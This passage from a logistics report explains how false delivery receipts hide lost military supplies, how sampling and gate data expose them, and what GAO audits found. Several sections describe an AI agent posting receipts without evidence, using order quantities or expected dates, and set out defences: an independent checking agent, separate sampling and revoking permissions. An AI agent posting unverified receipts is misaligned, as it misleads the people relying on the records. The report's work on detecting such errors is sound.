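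Missing acknowledgements have also been too common for a manager to treat each one as a sign of lost goods. Before the 2016 change, fewer than 70 percent of acknowledgements for goods shipped directly from vendors reached the agency within 30 days. For some classes of supply, including repair parts, the share was still below 70 percent up to five months after shipment. These figures are ten years old.

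### One lost crate, with and without a false receipt

Suppose a depot ships a crate of 20 truck batteries by sea to a company overseas. Port staff send the crate to the wrong base, where it sits in a yard. The table shows what happens if the company keeps an honest record, with and without a timely report, and what happens if an agent posts a false receipt on day 20.

| Day | Honest record, reported on time | Honest record, nobody reports | False receipt on day 20 |
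|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Due-in open | Due-in open | Due-in closed, acknowledgement sent |
| 76 | Company reports non-receipt | Company sends nothing | Company has nothing to report |
| 81 | No follow-up needed | Manager follows up | No follow-up |
| 91 | No reply due | Reply due, none sent | No reply due |
| After 91 | Company is already looking for the crate | Manager may close the order, but the due-in stays open | Both records show a delivery |

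The Defense Logistics Agency treats tracing a shipment and filing a claim for it as separate tasks with their own deadlines, so even if the company reports on time, it cannot assume that its report will start a search.

If nobody reports the missing batteries, the company still gets a follow-up on day 81 and perhaps a D9 after day 91. If it has not replied by day 111, the manager includes the delay in a management report. The company's own due-in is also still open, so a clerk has four chances to notice that the batteries are missing.

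After the false receipt, the company gets none of these warnings. The management report counts how many shipments each unit has acknowledged, so the company with the false receipt looks better than the one that forgot to report, even though both are missing their batteries. Probably nobody will notice that the receipt is false until a mechanic goes to the shelf for a battery.

Some of the evidence may be harder to find by the time someone discovers a false entry. In 2016, according to the Defense Logistics Agency, two central tracking files kept an order for only 90 days after reporting its acknowledgement. A clerk who found an empty shelf six months after shipment could no longer have looked up the order in either file.

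### Taking back a wrong acknowledgement

If the crate turns up on day 95, the company that reported non-receipt sends a new acknowledgement for the 20 batteries. This corrects the order's record but leaves the old monthly reports unchanged.

The Defense Logistics Agency states that a unit that acknowledges goods in error "will not correct" the acknowledgement, but must point out the error in the remarks of a supply discrepancy report, the form for reporting missing, wrong or damaged goods. The manager considers acknowledgements when deciding whether such a report is valid, so a company that has acknowledged batteries it never received has to explain why its earlier message was wrong. Useful remarks would include the date of the acknowledgement, the account that posted the receipt, the evidence for the receipt, and the result of the search for the batteries.

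This rule covers only the message to the supplier. The company should still correct its own stock balance at once, because that balance determines when the system orders more batteries.

The company may get no error message. The central message hub rejects an acknowledgement in the older format if the quantity is blank or contains a letter, but a wrong but plausible number would pass this check. If an acknowledgement matches no shipment, the manager uses it only for quality control and does not send it back, so an agent that acknowledged the wrong document number might never find out.

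An unnecessary report of non-receipt is easier to reverse than a false acknowledgement, although it can lead to a duplicate order.

### Comparing receipts with other evidence

A check can expose a false receipt only if it uses information that did not come from the receipt. Gate readers, carriers, mechanics and the depot's shipping dates can provide it. Each sign below is a reason to inspect the goods, though it can have an innocent cause.

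| Warning sign | How a false receipt produces it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No gate read and no carrier delivery record | Nothing arrived | A dead tag or a broken reader |
| Receipt posted before the goods could have arrived | The agent relied on the shipping notice | A wrong ship date, or a switch to air freight |
| Many receipts on the exact expected date | The agent relied on the date | A supplier with a regular delivery run |
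| Many receipts in the same minute | The agent worked through a list | A clerk's scanner uploading a backlog after a network failure |
| Always the full quantity | The agent copied the number from the order | Receipts based on unopened cartons |
| Stock on the record but no issues | The shelf is empty | An item that units rarely need |
| Mechanics waiting for an item that is "in stock" | The shelf is empty | Staff put the item in the wrong place |

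Gate data can also help to estimate how many receipts are false. In the earlier invented example, the reader detected 95 percent of shipments that had arrived and wrongly reported 2 percent of those that had not. Let *u* be the share of receipts with no gate read and *f* the share that are false. Then:

*u* = 0.05 × (1 − *f*) + 0.98 × *f*

so *f* = (*u* − 0.05) / 0.93

If a reader misses 5 percent of the shipments that arrive, then 5 percent of true receipts will have no read. If 8 percent of all receipts have no read, about 3 percent are probably false. To make this estimate, an office would first have to measure its own reader's error rates, using shipments that people had looked for and counted.

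A clerk can use the same data to decide which receipts to check first. Suppose 10 of 1,000 receipts are false. About 59 would have no read, and by checking only those, the clerk would find nearly all of the 10 false ones.

To spot receipts posted too early, an office needs a realistic minimum delivery time for each route, calculated from deliveries that people have scanned or counted. If it uses the agent's own receipt dates, past false receipts will make impossible deliveries look normal. In the battery example, the standard allows 76 days for a surface shipment to the Middle East, so a receipt dated day 20 would be worth checking, though a fast voyage could explain it.

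A long run of receipts that match their orders can also be a sign of false entries. Suppose one delivery in 20 contains the wrong quantity. The chance that 100 careful counts would all match the orders is then 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent. If an agent's last 100 "counted" receipts all match, the quantities probably came from the orders.

A lack of issues is most informative for items in steady use. The maintenance company in the earlier example uses two fuel filters a day, so someone should check the shelf after five days without an issue. A gap of five days would mean nothing for a gearbox that the company needs twice a year.

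An AI agent can run all these comparisons every night and give a clerk a short list of shelves to check. It should use a different account from the agent that posts receipts and have no permission to change receipts. The posting agent should not be able to see the list or edit the data behind it.

### How many receipts to count

Some false receipts will show none of these signs, so an office also needs to choose receipts at random and look for the goods. If a share *p* of all receipts is false, the chance that *n* random checks will find no false receipt is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, the office needs:

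*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

| Share of receipts that are false | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 percent | 598 |
| 1 percent | 299 |
| 2 percent | 149 |
| 5 percent | 59 |
| 10 percent | 29 |

At ten minutes per check, 299 checks take about 50 hours and 59 take about 10. An office can spread the work over a month by checking a few receipts each day.

If 299 checks find no false receipts, the office can be fairly confident that fewer than 1 percent of its receipts are false, but it can't conclude that none are. If 300 checks find three false receipts, the best estimate is 1 percent, but the true share could plausibly be between 0.2 and 2.9 percent.

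The formula assumes a very large number of receipts. A small office needs fewer checks. If 6 of its 600 receipts are false, 235 checks give the same 95 percent chance of finding at least one. The formula also assumes that a check always recognizes a false receipt. If counters miss one in five false receipts, perhaps because they mistake filters from another order for the ones they are looking for, 373 checks are needed instead of 299.

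To find false receipts, the office should start with a receipt and then look for the goods it lists. Starting with the goods on the shelf and looking for their receipts is useful for finding unrecorded goods, but it will not expose a false receipt. Software should pick the receipts at random, and the person counting should not see the recorded quantity beforehand. The count should happen within a day or two, because mechanics will soon have used some of the goods.

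Receipts posted by agents need to be sampled separately from those posted by people. Suppose an office posts 2,000 receipts a month. An agent posts 200 of them and gets 10 wrong, or 5 percent. Clerks post the other 1,800 and get 9 wrong, or 0.5 percent. Overall, slightly under 1 percent are false. A random sample of 59 from all 2,000 would include only about six of the agent's receipts and would have a 43 percent chance of finding any false receipt. If all 59 came from the agent's receipts, the chance would be above 95 percent.

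The office also needs to sample the clerks' entries, or it cannot tell whether the agent is doing worse than they are. It should start a new sample whenever the agent's model, instructions or tools change, because the old results are from a different agent.

### What audits have found

Most of the audits below started with shipped or issued goods and looked for proof that they had arrived. This method finds missing receipts, but a false receipt would usually pass as proof.

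GAO's *Inventory Management* (1988) examined whether the military could show that goods it had paid for had reached its storage sites. The auditors could not determine the status of 5 of 121 Army shipments, worth $491,000. The status of 48 of 140 overdue Navy shipments, worth $154,000, was also unclear. The Air Force could not account for 22 shipments worth about $330,000. Wrong data on shipping documents and receiving reports left the Defense Logistics Agency with no record of 12 of the 62 examined shipments it had received.

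These numbers show how managers can weaken a rule by not enforcing it fully. The Defense Logistics Agency's policy was to investigate missing shipments worth more than $100, but its managers did not expect anyone to follow up unless the value exceeded $10,000. The 48 Navy shipments were worth about $3,200 each on average, so under that practice nobody would have had to look for one of average value. The numbers do not allow a fair comparison between the services, since the Navy's shipments were already overdue.

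GAO recommended that the services routinely follow up on missing shipments and compare their supply records with their payment records. It later listed both recommendations as implemented. The evidence it cited for the second was a policy statement from the Secretary of Defense's office.

Seventeen years later, the Army still had trouble matching shipments to receipts. GAO's *Defense Inventory* (2005) reported that auditors could not find matching receipts for 42 percent of the shipments of unclassified parts that two Army commands had sent to contractors for repair. The unmatched shipments were worth $481.7 million. The auditors chose 200 of them at random and asked the contractors to check their property records. From the answers and some follow-up work, they estimated that about 15 percent of the unmatched shipments, worth roughly $68 million, had no confirmed receipt.

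Most of the apparent gap therefore came from arrivals that the Army had not recorded. But the auditors relied largely on the contractors' records and did not count the parts, so they could have accepted a false receipt in a contractor's system as confirmation. An office looking for false receipts could reverse the method by drawing 200 receipts at random and asking to see the goods.

A much larger gap appeared in the program to arm Iraq's new security forces. GAO's *Stabilizing Iraq* (2007) compared the number of weapons that a former US commander reported issuing by September 2005 with the command's property books:

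| Item | Reported as issued | In the property books | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AK-47 rifles | 185,000 | 75,000 | 110,000 |
| Pistols | 170,000 | 90,000 | 80,000 |
| Body armor | 215,000 | 80,000 | 135,000 |
| Helmets | 140,000 | 25,000 | 115,000 |

The US forces could not fully account for 190,000 rifles and pistols. The figure doesn't show how many were lost or stolen, because the command kept no central record before December 2005. It also often failed to collect documents showing which Iraqi unit received what, and when. Former officials blamed a staff shortage and the lack of a working distribution network. The command later tried to recover the old records, but the books were still incomplete in January 2007.

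Similar gaps appeared in a later program for forces fighting the Islamic State. The watchdog group POGO's *Defense Audit Reveals $1 Billion in Missing Receipts* reports that only 566 (about 4 percent) of 13,674 items sent to Iraq and Kuwait in 2016 had receipts. None of those receipts gave the date the item arrived in either country. Officers at each site kept their own spreadsheets.

Even an inventory may rely partly on records. *Container Management* (Preston, 2013) describes a 2012 inventory that verified the locations of 260,000 of the roughly 319,000 containers the US government owned, or 82 percent. The other 59,000 were not necessarily lost, because the inventory was not a complete physical count. Some containers that the government had bought from shipping lines kept their old markings, so they looked like rentals.

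The DoD's financial records remain unreliable, and in November 2026 it failed its annual audit for the ninth year in a row. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organising finances* (2026), 14 of its 25 separately audited organizations passed, up from 11 the year before. Those 14 hold 56 percent of the department's assets. An organization that passes has financial statements that are fair overall, but any particular shelf may not hold what its record shows.

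The Army has found inventory errors while preparing for a clean audit. Reuters' *Too many trucks, too many zeros* (2026) reports that staff who typed vehicle serial numbers into a maintenance system sometimes entered the letter O instead of a zero. The system then created a record for a second vehicle, so the Army appeared to own more trucks than it did. Officials found the mistake after combining data from many systems into one. They also found records of inventory that the Army had already used. Such records can block new orders, just as a false receipt can.

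The Army hopes to use machine learning to flag recurring errors, such as a mistyped zero, before they reach the accounts. The DoD already uses AI tools from Palantir and xAI to automate financial reconciliations, and its chief financial officer told Reuters that AI lets auditors test more data. These tools should be good at finding records that don't match, but a false receipt usually matches the other records, so comparing more of them would not expose it.

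DoD inspectors compared the Ukraine aid database with the Polish hub's records, in one of the few checks that started with entries marked as delivered. Most of the sampled deliveries were incomplete, but an audit that looked only for missing delivery entries would have passed them all.

### What to do after finding a false receipt

Suppose a clerk goes to get a filter and finds the shelf empty, though the record shows 60 in stock. The log shows that an AI agent posted the receipt on the expected delivery date, without a scan.

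The office should immediately withdraw the agent's permission to post receipts and acknowledgements. The agent can keep its read access, since staff may need it for the search. Before anyone changes the agent's setup, the office should save its logs, instructions and the name of the model version, or it may be impossible to work out later why the agent posted the receipt. If other offices use the same agent, the office should tell them about the problem that day.

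Staff should next find every entry that the agent made in the same way. They should search by type of evidence as well as by item, because an agent that treats a delivery date as proof of delivery is as likely to do so for batteries as for filters. If the search finds, say, 240 receipts from the past six weeks with no scan to support them, and the agent can also update work orders, the office should check those orders too, starting with those for dangerous faults. It should keep the affected vehicles off the road until an inspector has seen them.

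Staff then count the goods listed on the 240 receipts. At ten minutes each, that takes 40 hours, or one day for five people. They should begin with parts that would put equipment out of action if they were missing. Reversing all 240 receipts would be quicker but would create new errors. If the goods are there for 205 of them, the reversals would remove those deliveries from the record, and the system could reorder many of the items. Until the count is done, the record should show these balances as unconfirmed, and a person should approve any order based on them.

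The counters may also find unrecorded goods. If they can't identify the document number, the Defense Logistics Agency tells the unit to post the goods under a local number and not to send an acknowledgement.

Suppose the count confirms that 35 of the receipts are false. For each one, the clerk corrects the balance with a new entry and leaves the original visible so a later reader can see what happened. The unit also sends the supplier a discrepancy report identifying the false acknowledgement. Staff remove the false deliveries from the history the system uses to set reorder points and correct any demand figures that fell while the shelf was empty.

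Correcting the balances may trigger many new orders. A person should review them before they are sent, because some of the missing goods may still be in a nearby yard and a neighboring unit may have spares. Only parts needed to get equipment working again should get high priority, because marking 35 orders for ordinary goods as urgent would delay the few that really are.

The office also has to tell everyone who relied on the false balances, and it should not wait for the replacements to arrive. System logs may show who viewed or downloaded the data. In the filter example, the office has to tell the convoy planner and the neighboring unit that expected 30 filters. Each needs to know the item, the correct quantity and when the record became wrong. The planner can put a box on the next truck if told that the company has had no filters since day 20, but could not act on a general warning that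 some balances may be inaccurate.
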